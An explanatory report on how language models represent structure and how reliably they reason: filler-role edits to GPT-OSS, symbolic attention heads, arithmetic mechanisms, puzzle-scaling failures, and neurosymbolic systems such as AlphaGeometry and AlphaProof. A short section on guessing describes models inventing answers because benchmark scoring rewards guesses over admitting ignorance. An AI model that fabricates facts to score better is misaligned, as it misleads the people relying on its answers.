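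(5, 4, 5, 3) − (2, 1, 4, 2) + (6, 3, 2, 1) = (9, 6, 3, 2)

This is exactly the code for "cats chase cats".

Editing GPT-OSS takes more work because the vector for each word also contains information about the words before it. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the researchers had to edit the vectors for "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop in every layer. They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and GPT-OSS gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases. In one arithmetic edit, the model was given −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. The researchers edited its vectors to change the 3 to an 8, which should have changed the answer to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time.

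They could also move a word without changing it. In one example, GPT-OSS had to put the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. Subtracting "polite" as a description of the object and adding it as a description of the subject should produce "The polite economists stop the tourists". Moving an adjective worked in 98% of cases, and moving a prepositional phrase worked in 89%.

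One might suspect that such edits merely change a word's place in the line. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" so that it describes the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth. The moves differ grammatically because the librarian is the object of the first sentence but only part of a phrase describing the object in the second. In sentences like these, edits succeeded at least 94% of the time when they were designed for the same grammatical move and at most 7% when they were designed for the other. If only position mattered, the mismatched edits would have worked too. The difference was smaller for sentences with relative clauses ("who advises the ambassador"), where mismatched edits worked up to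 61% of the time. So GPT-OSS seems to store grammatical structure and word order together.

### Pairings the equation had not seen

The last test checks whether the network represents fillers and roles separately. McCoy and colleagues refitted the equation without examples of certain pairings, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on examples that contained them. The network had seen these pairings in training. If it had an unrelated code for each pairing, the other examples would not reveal the missing codes, and one could do no better than guess which leftover letter goes in which empty place. Guessing would be right half the time with two missing pairings and one time in six with three.

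They first tested the equation on two artificial networks whose construction they knew. One represented fillers and roles separately, and the other used a random code for every pairing. When fitted to all the pairings, the equation matched both networks, but it extended to new pairings only in the first. A good fit on familiar pairings is therefore weak evidence that a network represents fillers and roles separately.

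The equation did much better than guessing on the trained networks, except for one type of small network on the alternating task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. In preliminary runs with two missing pairings, the equation scored 94% on syllogisms and about 100% on code and the three language tasks, but only 43% on arithmetic, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the arithmetic data included too little variety, with only seven of the ten digits in each position, whereas the task of rewriting sentences in the passive had at least 60 nouns. Another is that GPT-OSS stores numbers differently from words.

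DISCOVER has other limits. The researchers have to supply the roles, which they did by writing parsing rules for each task, so the method cannot find a structure nobody has thought of. A good fit shows that the equation contains everything the network uses, but the equation may also contain information the network doesn't use. For example, roles based on both ends of a list would fit a network that counts only from the left. The tasks were narrow, since the arithmetic problems had three numbers between −9 and 9 and a short symbolic program could have solved any of the six tasks perfectly. The method has not yet been tested on ordinary conversation, which is harder because of its idioms and partly regular patterns.

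### Attention heads that handle variables

DISCOVER describes how networks store structure, whereas Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network that operate on it. They gave Meta's Llama3-70B puzzles such as "lamp river lamp", "gold seven gold", "chair mint", where the next word should be "chair". Some puzzles followed this ABA pattern and others followed ABB. The words were random, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns of syllables to argue that seven-month-old babies think with variables.

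Llama got 95% of the puzzles right. Yang and colleagues traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads link the third word of each example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on mainly where that word stood, so the second "lamp" becomes "an A".
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back at the third item of each example and predict that an A comes next.
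3. In the late layers, retrieval heads find the word that is A in the unfinished example, which is "chair".

The last step resembles following an address in list processing.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of puzzles in which the same word stood for different variables. "Lamp" is an A in "lamp river lamp" but a B in "river lamp lamp". They copied the output of a head from the second puzzle into the first. If the head coded the word, the model's answer should stay the same, since the word is the same, but if it coded the variable, the answer should switch from "chair" to "mint". A small number of heads caused this switch. Disabling the heads in any one of the groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were disabled.

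The variables were not completely abstract. The outputs of the first two groups depended mostly on the variable, but also slightly on the word. Yang and colleagues therefore say the model carries out an approximate version of the procedure.

Symbolic mechanisms may not depend on the transformer's attention, even though attention resembles looking things up. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of puzzle. They then replaced the average vector for "A" with the average vector for "B", or the reverse, and counted how often the network's answer changed accordingly. With a large vocabulary, the answer changed in every case for both an ordinary transformer and a plain network without attention, though the transformer learned faster.

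The variety of the training data mattered much more. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules solved new puzzles, but swapping the variable changed only 5% of their answers. With ten rules, it changed 95%. The networks trained on less varied data had apparently found a statistical shortcut, though some developed variables when trained long after reaching high accuracy. The study reproduced only part of Yang and colleagues' findings. The small transformers had symbol abstraction heads but lacked the other two groups of heads, and instead applied the rule by gradually rotating a vector.

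### How networks add numbers

People add large numbers by working through the digits and carrying, which is a symbolic procedure. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned a different method for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network placed the numbers on circles and added their angles.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found signs of the same method in three language models adding numbers below 100. The models' vectors for numbers lie roughly on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. Take 27 + 15:

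- On the circle of 100 steps, each step is 3.6°. The angles are 97.2° and 54°, which add up to 151.2°, or 42 steps.
- On the circle of 10 steps, each step is 36°. Only the last digits count, so the angles are 252° and 180°. They add up to 432°, which is one full turn and 72°, or 2 steps.

On the larger circle, 42 is only 3.6° from 41 and 43, so a little noise could cause a mistake. The smaller circle shows that the answer ends in 2. The straight line can distinguish 42 from 142.

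Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by substituting it for the real vectors in GPT-J, a model from 2021. At the best layer, the helix had about 86% of the real vectors' effect on the answer for addition, but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5. They could not find the step that adds the angles. They suspect that the models use identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some small networks average the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles.

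Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about four models, two of which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied. In their account, the models combine many rough rules instead of using a single method. For example, one unit in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. If a second unit made answers ending in 8 more likely, the two units would overlap on 158, 168 and 178. If a third did the same for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 158 would be the only answer that all three made more likely. Hinton's family-tree network combined its micro-inferences in much the same way.

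About 200 units in each later layer were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these fitted a pattern the researchers could name. When they disabled all the units for one pattern, accuracy on problems that matched it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The problems the model got wrong matched more units than the ones it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the matching units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total on the problems it got wrong.

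The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A unit that responds to even answers detects a position on a circle of 2 steps, and one that responds to answers ending in 8 detects a position on a circle of 10. The helix may therefore describe how the models store numbers, while the rough rules describe what individual units do with them. The remaining disagreement is about whether the units together carry out one algorithm, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that theirs may be one of several methods a model uses at once.

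Both accounts are consistent with the edits to GPT-OSS. A model could store "3, as the second number" as a filler in a role and still use circles or rough rules to multiply it. The arrangement of the problem would then be symbolic and the calculation subsymbolic. However, even the arrangement may not be fully systematic, given the poor result for arithmetic on unseen pairings.

### Three readings

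Eliminativism holds that symbols are at best a loose description of what a network does, so a theory of thinking can do without them. The rough rules for arithmetic support this view, because nothing in them corresponds to carrying a digit. Griffiths and colleagues give another supporting example. Researchers have identified the attention heads that GPT-2 uses to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people, but this mechanism breaks down after small changes in sentence structure that would not affect a real rule of grammar. The edits are harder for eliminativism to explain. A loose description might predict a network's answers, but it is hard to see how it could specify a change to thousands of numbers that makes the network attach an adjective to a different noun.

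Implementationalism, the position of Fodor and Pylyshyn, holds that a network can behave systematically only by running a symbol system. The near-perfect scores of the small letter networks fit this view well, as does the three-step procedure in Llama. However, Llama's variables also carry traces of particular words, which does not fit. Renaming PASSWORD as XQ7 makes no difference to a symbolic spam filter, but in Llama the choice of word slightly changes the variable itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. The evidence is also incomplete, because Chalmers's test concerns a network's whole computation and DISCOVER covers only what the network stores.

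McCoy and colleagues prefer limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks are close to, but not exactly, symbol systems. They point out that their edits to GPT-OSS usually worked, but not always. This is weak support, since some edits may have failed only because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles.

McCoy and colleagues' better evidence comes from the full stops of complicated sentences. The network that reconstructed these sentences had trained on GPT-OSS's real vectors, yet it got 71% right from the real vectors and 96% from the equation's. They infer that the real vectors contain a blurred version of the structure and that the equation sharpens it. But the full stop's vector presumably also helps the model predict the next sentence, and the equation may have removed the information used for that. In that case, the real vectors could contain the exact structure alongside other information.

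Limitivism fits the language models best so far, but it is the easiest of the three to satisfy, since almost any partial match supports it. Smolensky originally made the stronger claim that the numerical description would explain the cases where the rules fail. Researchers have found such cases, but they do not yet know whether these departures from the rules are noise or help networks handle the parts of language that follow no strict rule.

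### Structured codes and failures to generalize

If networks store fillers and roles separately, as in a tensor product representation, they should handle new combinations of the two easily. Yet many have failed on such combinations, including "hedgehog" as an object in the COGS test.

The evidence on unseen pairings does not contradict these failures, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairings only from the equation, not from the network's training. Their result shows that the network's codes for combinations it was trained on follow a regular pattern, but not that it can produce the right code for a new combination.

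McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difference with word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". But the program that learns these vectors is a table with one row per word, and every row starts out random. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, its row would stay random and the sum would no longer match it, however regular the rest of the table was. Similarly, training may have shaped a network's codes for "hedgehog as subject" and "cake as object" but not the one for "hedgehog as object". McCoy and colleagues offer this as a possibility that nobody has yet tested in larger networks. A network may also form the right code without its later layers having learned to use it.

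Li and Webb's experiments suggest that the gap closes when the vocabulary is large enough. In one version, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. With 100 tokens and two rules, the networks did well on new puzzles of the same kind but failed when the researchers swapped the roles of the two halves, much as the COGS networks failed with "hedgehog". With larger vocabularies, networks passed the swapped test as well.

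## How reliably do language models reason without symbolic tools?

Many language models can run programs while they work on a problem. A model asked to multiply two 30-digit numbers can write a line of Python and have the interpreter, a symbolic system, compute the answer. A correct answer is then weak evidence of how well the network reasons on its own. Researchers have to withhold code interpreters and solvers to test that, and a score is hard to interpret unless readers know whether they did.

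### Written steps

A transformer can do only a fixed amount of computation before choosing the next token. A model with 80 layers gets 80 rounds of attention, even if the problem takes 500 steps that each depend on the one before. Writing out the intermediate steps, called chain of thought, gets around this limit. Each new token starts another 80 rounds, and the text stores earlier results for the model to use. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, it can write 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two to get 1,692.

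In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their largest model, PaLM, got 17.9% right without running code, after seeing eight example problems with only the answers. When the examples also showed the working, it wrote out its own steps and got 56.9% right, still without running code. Adding a calculator raised the score only to 58.6%, so most of the gain came from dividing the problems into steps.

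Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made models much better at using such steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained this way without examples of written reasoning. During training, the model raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, from 15.6% to 71.0% without using code. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it learned to recheck its work and try other approaches.

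Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement is new ability. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models without this training often catch up if they get many attempts at each problem and one correct attempt counts as success. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without long reasoning, giving both kinds the same total number of tokens. The two kinds did about equally well on an older set of competition problems, but the reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME. The newer problems may have needed more reasoning, or the models may have been less likely to have seen them in training. Even if the training adds no new ability, making success more reliable is a large gain, because a user usually cannot tell which of a hundred attempts is correct.

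### Is written reasoning symbol manipulation?

A model's written steps consist of symbols, and they also fit other parts of Newell and Simon's description of a physical symbol system. An expression stays the same once the model has written it, and some expressions designate processes. For example, a model that writes "now check the case where n is odd" will usually then check it.

The case against reliability is that nothing ensures each line a language model writes follows from the lines above it. A rule interpreter applies a rule whenever the condition matches, whatever the tokens are called, but in a language model, wording that has no bearing on the logic can change the probabilities of the next token. Extra tokens can even help when they mean nothing. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to solve two artificial problems by writing rows of dots where the steps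 would normally go, although this took specially designed training data.

Both sides are partly right, because a model's written steps are symbolic but the process that produces them is not. Similarly, a person working on paper can misapply a rule even though the page preserves the symbols exactly. The written steps also may not be the ones that led to the model's answer. Researchers can test how close the process comes to a symbolic one by changing the names in a problem, since a symbolic procedure would still give an equivalent answer.

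### School problems with altered details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps without a code tool.

The changes affected the results. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Most models also did better on the original questions than on a typical new set, perhaps because some of the originals were in their training data. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, the difference was negligible.

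Adding irrelevant clauses had the largest effect, reducing every model's accuracy, in one case by more than 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question often made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

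Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of names and numbers on 20 of the models, again without code. After accounting for the fact that fifty versions of one question are not independent evidence, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. In a separate test, the models wrote Python functions for an interpreter to run, and larger numbers no longer lowered the scores, so part of the original drop came from trouble with arithmetic rather than with working out what to calculate. With only 100 underlying questions, the test could have missed real effects in the other 12 models, but the evidence is too weak to support a general claim about language models.

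Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the test of irrelevant clauses, which was the stronger part of the original case. Newer results suggest that this weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds distracting text to the same 100 problems, apparently without giving the models tools, and reports that only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapses. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares different kinds of added clause for a model answering in text:

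- Descriptive clauses without numbers made no measurable difference.
- Descriptive clauses with numbers lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the model wrote out its steps.
- Clauses that seemed to call for a calculation, like the one about small kiwis, lowered it by about twice as much.

The model was therefore not just struggling with longer questions.

The best 2026 models do well on the basic GSM-Symbolic test. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and 94.3% when each had an extra relevant clause. Ni does not describe any code tool. The survey's scores for other models are less trustworthy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on the harder questions (85.5%) than on the easier ones (75.7%), and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored only 26.4%, which suggests a problem with answer formatting.

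A symbolic solver given 44 + 58 + 2 × 44 will always return 190, but someone must first translate the problem into arithmetic. Daniel Bobrow's 1964 program STUDENT did the translation itself by matching sentences to fixed patterns, so it could handle only a narrow range of English. Recognizing that a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count takes the kind of everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff tried to write down.

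### Scaling up puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which the Tufts robot experiment also used. It has three pegs, and the player may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks to another peg takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens but had no code tool. A simulator checked every move in 25 attempts at each size.

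On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks, which take at least 255 moves to solve. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Putting the complete algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

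*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that models failed because they had to list every move. In a preliminary test, several models did very well with 15 disks when they could write a program that prints the solution instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. Because the models did not have to run the program, this shows that they knew the method, a standard textbook exercise, but not that they could carry it out. Output limits also explain failures on only the largest puzzles. If each move takes about ten tokens, a list for 13 disks would exceed 64,000 tokens, but a list for eight disks would take only about 2,550.

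*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles were also impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. Six or more pairs cannot cross if the boat holds three people. Counting these cases as failures was a mistake, but it did not produce the main result, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 trips.

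A better explanation is that the chance of making an error grows with the number of moves. A model that gets each move right with probability p completes an n-move puzzle with probability pⁿ.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if 99.9% of moves are right | Chance of success if 99.99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
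| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | 4% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a model's chance of success falls steeply as the number of disks grows, even though the model is equally accurate on every move. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle only about three more disks.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Models had to write out the first moves for ten disks with shuffled labels, and their accuracy fell with the number of moves much as it would if small random errors accumulated. But a fixed error rate does not explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, although it could get past move 100 with ten.

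Newer models still fail on large enough puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, among them GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The paper does not describe giving the models a code tool. Accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Utsho and colleagues interpret the abrupt drop as a sign that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb instead of an algorithm. This inference is weak because their own formula for success, which is also the one used for the table, predicts an abrupt drop even for a system that follows the right algorithm with rare mistakes.

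Checking each move separately can prevent errors from adding up. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They supplied the strategy, and each call to the model covered only one move. An ordinary program collected answers for each move until one led by several votes, then passed the new position to the next call. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 times and its errors are independent, a lead of three votes reduces the risk of a wrong move to about one in a billion. The model could not run code, but its success depended partly on the symbolic program that tracked the disks and counted the votes.

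A symbolic program of a few lines solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and a short proof shows that it is correct in every case. Even so, at a billion moves a second, the program would take about 585 years to solve the puzzle with 64 disks.

### Competition and research mathematics

A mathematical competition proof may take only a page or two, so small errors have less room to add up, and the main difficulty is finding an idea. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. Both models solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind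 said its model worked in ordinary language from start to finish and had some general advice about Olympiad problems in its instructions. A year earlier, people had to translate the problems into a formal language before Google DeepMind's systems could work on them.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the IMO result was a smaller advance than it seemed, because Deep Think had already solved a harder problem from that year's US olympiad. But the IMO problems were new, so the models could not have memorized the solutions. Solving them is strong evidence against the view that models only repeat familiar solution steps, unless "familiar" covers general methods of proof, which human contestants also learn from examples. People still had to check the proofs, so the result does not show that they were reliable in the way a symbolic proof is.

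Scores on FrontierMath have risen even faster. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the benchmark as 300 questions ranging from advanced undergraduate problems to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The best score was 2% before OpenAI's o3 and 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest section.

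These scores are not directly comparable with the Olympiad results, because Epoch AI let models write and run Python in its original FrontierMath tests, and it is unclear whether they could do so in the 2026 runs. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. No training text contained these solutions, so they are further evidence against mere imitation. However, they do not measure what a network can do by itself, because the models may have run code to find them.

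### Long exact calculations

Models that can write original proofs still make mistakes in long arithmetic. Ni tested three models on basic tasks, such as adding two numbers or finding a particular digit, using whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Ni does not describe giving the models a code tool. The table shows how often the whole answer was right.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
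|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

One cause of arithmetic errors is that models write the leftmost digits first, while people add from right to left so they can carry. The first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the question. For example, 49,995 + 4 is 49,999, but 49,995 + 5 is 50,000. Some models also split similar numbers into tokens differently, which adds to the problem. The number 12345 might be a single token, while 12346 is split into 123 and 46.

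Written steps help with arithmetic because the model can work through the columns in order and record each carry. With longer numbers, high reasoning raised Gemini 3's score by almost 22 percentage points but used about 21 times as many tokens. With shorter numbers, it lowered the score, since every extra step is a chance to make a mistake.

The addition method taught in school is a symbolic procedure that works for numbers of any length. A computer with enough memory can carry it out exactly, and numbers twice as long take only roughly twice as many steps. A language model is not guaranteed to add correctly, even if it can state the method perfectly.

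### Guessing

Even valid reasoning gives unreliable conclusions if a model invents one of the premises. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this when answering factual questions from memory, without tools. The firm calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

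In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis found rates between 4% and 59% for leading models. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to 236 of the other 400 at a rate of 59%, but only 16 at a rate of 4%.

A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate does not mean that it answers many questions correctly. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

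Language models guess partly because of how developers score their answers. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. The large differences between leading models suggest that guessing comes partly from training and is not just an unavoidable property of neural networks.

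A symbolic system can distinguish facts it has stored from facts it has not. If a database has no entry for Cara's mother, a search for her returns nothing. MYCIN prompted the physician for a fact when no rule could supply it. However, an empty result does not show that a statement is false.

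## How are the two approaches combined, and what does each part contribute?

A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with symbolic components. Usually the network makes predictions where nobody can write good rules, and the symbolic part carries out the steps that have to be exact. In 2020 the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted such systems into six categories. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) lists them roughly from the loosest combination to the tightest.

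| Category | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | Language models |
| 2 | A symbolic procedure calls a network for advice | AlphaGo, whose tree search uses a network to judge positions |
| 3 | A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons with them | A program that answers questions about pictures |
| 4 | Symbolic rules shape a network's training | A network trained on integrals that mathematical software has solved |
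| 5 | Rules become part of a network's loss or weights | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | A network contains a complete symbolic reasoner | None, according to Kautz |

Kautz's first category covers every language model, so his scheme is broader than the usual meaning of "neurosymbolic". Scaraggi and colleagues add that other classifications have appeared since, but none has become standard. The categories also don't specify how much each part contributes, which researchers have measured most thoroughly in geometry.

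### AlphaGeometry

Proofs in school geometry often depend on a point or line that the problem does not mention. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues presented in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), uses a language model to suggest these additions and a symbolic engine to make deductions. The engine applies rules of geometry by forward chaining and solves equations between angles, ratios and distances.

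In one of the paper's examples, the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C.

1. The engine deduces everything it can from the given facts and runs out of new conclusions without reaching the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and writes one construction, "D as the midpoint of BC".
3. The engine starts again with two more facts: BD = DC, and D lies on the line BC.
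4. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and both contain AD. The triangles are therefore congruent, so their angles at B and C are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

If the engine had failed again, the model would have suggested another point. On harder problems, the system explores up to 512 promising constructions at once. One problem from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad required three added points.

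The engine cannot try every point because there are infinitely many. The model needed examples of useful points, but few human geometry proofs exist in a form a program can read. The researchers therefore generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, had the engine deduce all it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used a point that the conclusion did not involve, that point became an example of a useful point to add. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs contained added points.

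Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 Olympiad problems that they had translated into the engine's language. The average gold medallist would solve about 26. The table also includes later systems.

| System | Source of added points | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | none | 14 |
| The engine with GPT-4 | a general language model | 15 |
| The engine with human-designed heuristics | hand-written rules | 18 |
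| The engine with Wu's method, 2024 | none | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, 2024 | a specially trained language model | 25 |
| Random points with a faster engine, 2025 | chance | 25 |
| HAGeo, 2025 | hand-written rules and chance | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2, 2025 | several language models | 30 |

The language model added 11 problems to the 14 that AlphaGeometry's engine solved alone, while hand-written rules added only four, but later work with purely symbolic methods narrowed the gap. Wu's method, from the 1970s, gives the points coordinates, turns the problem into polynomial equations and checks by algebra that the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with solving ten problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that it solved 15, 14 of them within five seconds on a laptop, although its proofs are unreadable.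 Wu's method solved 21 problems when run alongside AlphaGeometry's engine and 27 alongside the full AlphaGeometry system.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) matched AlphaGeometry's score by adding points at random. Their full system, HAGeo, measures an accurate drawing of the problem and prioritizes points that happen to have an extra geometric property, such as a midpoint that also lies on a circle. On a new set of 409 problems, with roughly equal numbers of attempts, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, the random method 50% and HAGeo 64%.

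The comparison is imperfect because Duan and colleagues' engine was about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and could reason about two names for the same point. Random points would have done worse with the original engine. Even so, much of AlphaGeometry's success evidently came from fast deduction and many attempts rather than from the model's insight. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence about their own models in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. Given a single attempt and no search, the models solved only two of 26 problems that needed an added point. With 32 attempts they solved nine. The researchers also divided the Olympiad geometry of 2000 to 2024 into 50 problems. The full system, which searches with several models at once and shares the facts each search has proved, solved 42 of them, while its engine alone solved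 16.

People can replace the trained model in geometry, but only if they know which points tend to be useful. The model learned this from random diagrams. The highest-scoring system still uses such models.

The symbolic part can also be wrong if there is an error in its rules or in the code that applies them. Duan and colleagues found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs was wrong because one step assumed, without proof, that three points lie on a line. They suspect a programming mistake.

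### Proof search with Lean

Lean, a general-purpose proof checker for mathematics, reduces this risk by limiting how much code people have to trust. A user states a theorem and applies tactics, which are small programs that change what remains to be proved. The tactics build a complete formal proof, and a compact program called the kernel checks every step. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, but it cannot make Lean accept an invalid one unless the kernel has a bug.

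Suppose the theorem is that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. A user, or a network, might proceed as follows:

1. Let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.
2. Lean now lists what is left to prove, which is that p is prime and that p is larger than n. The first follows from the definition of p.
3. For the second, suppose that p is at most n. Then p divides n!. It also divides n! + 1, so it must divide the difference, which is 1. No prime does, so p is larger than n.

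The hard part is thinking of n! + 1, just as the hard part of the triangle problem is thinking of D. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a transformer with 3 billion weights for this, which suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's tries the suggestions in Lean. Unlike a chess move, a tactic may split a goal into several, and the search then has to prove them all.

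A language model provided enough practice problems by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Inaccurate translations did not harm training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generated simpler or more general variants and trained on those first. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, after days of computing. Its results and AlphaGeometry2's together earned a silver-medal score.

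In such a system, Lean guarantees that the finished proof is correct and supplies the reward during training. Unlike a reward for correct final answers, this one never goes to faulty reasoning.

### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

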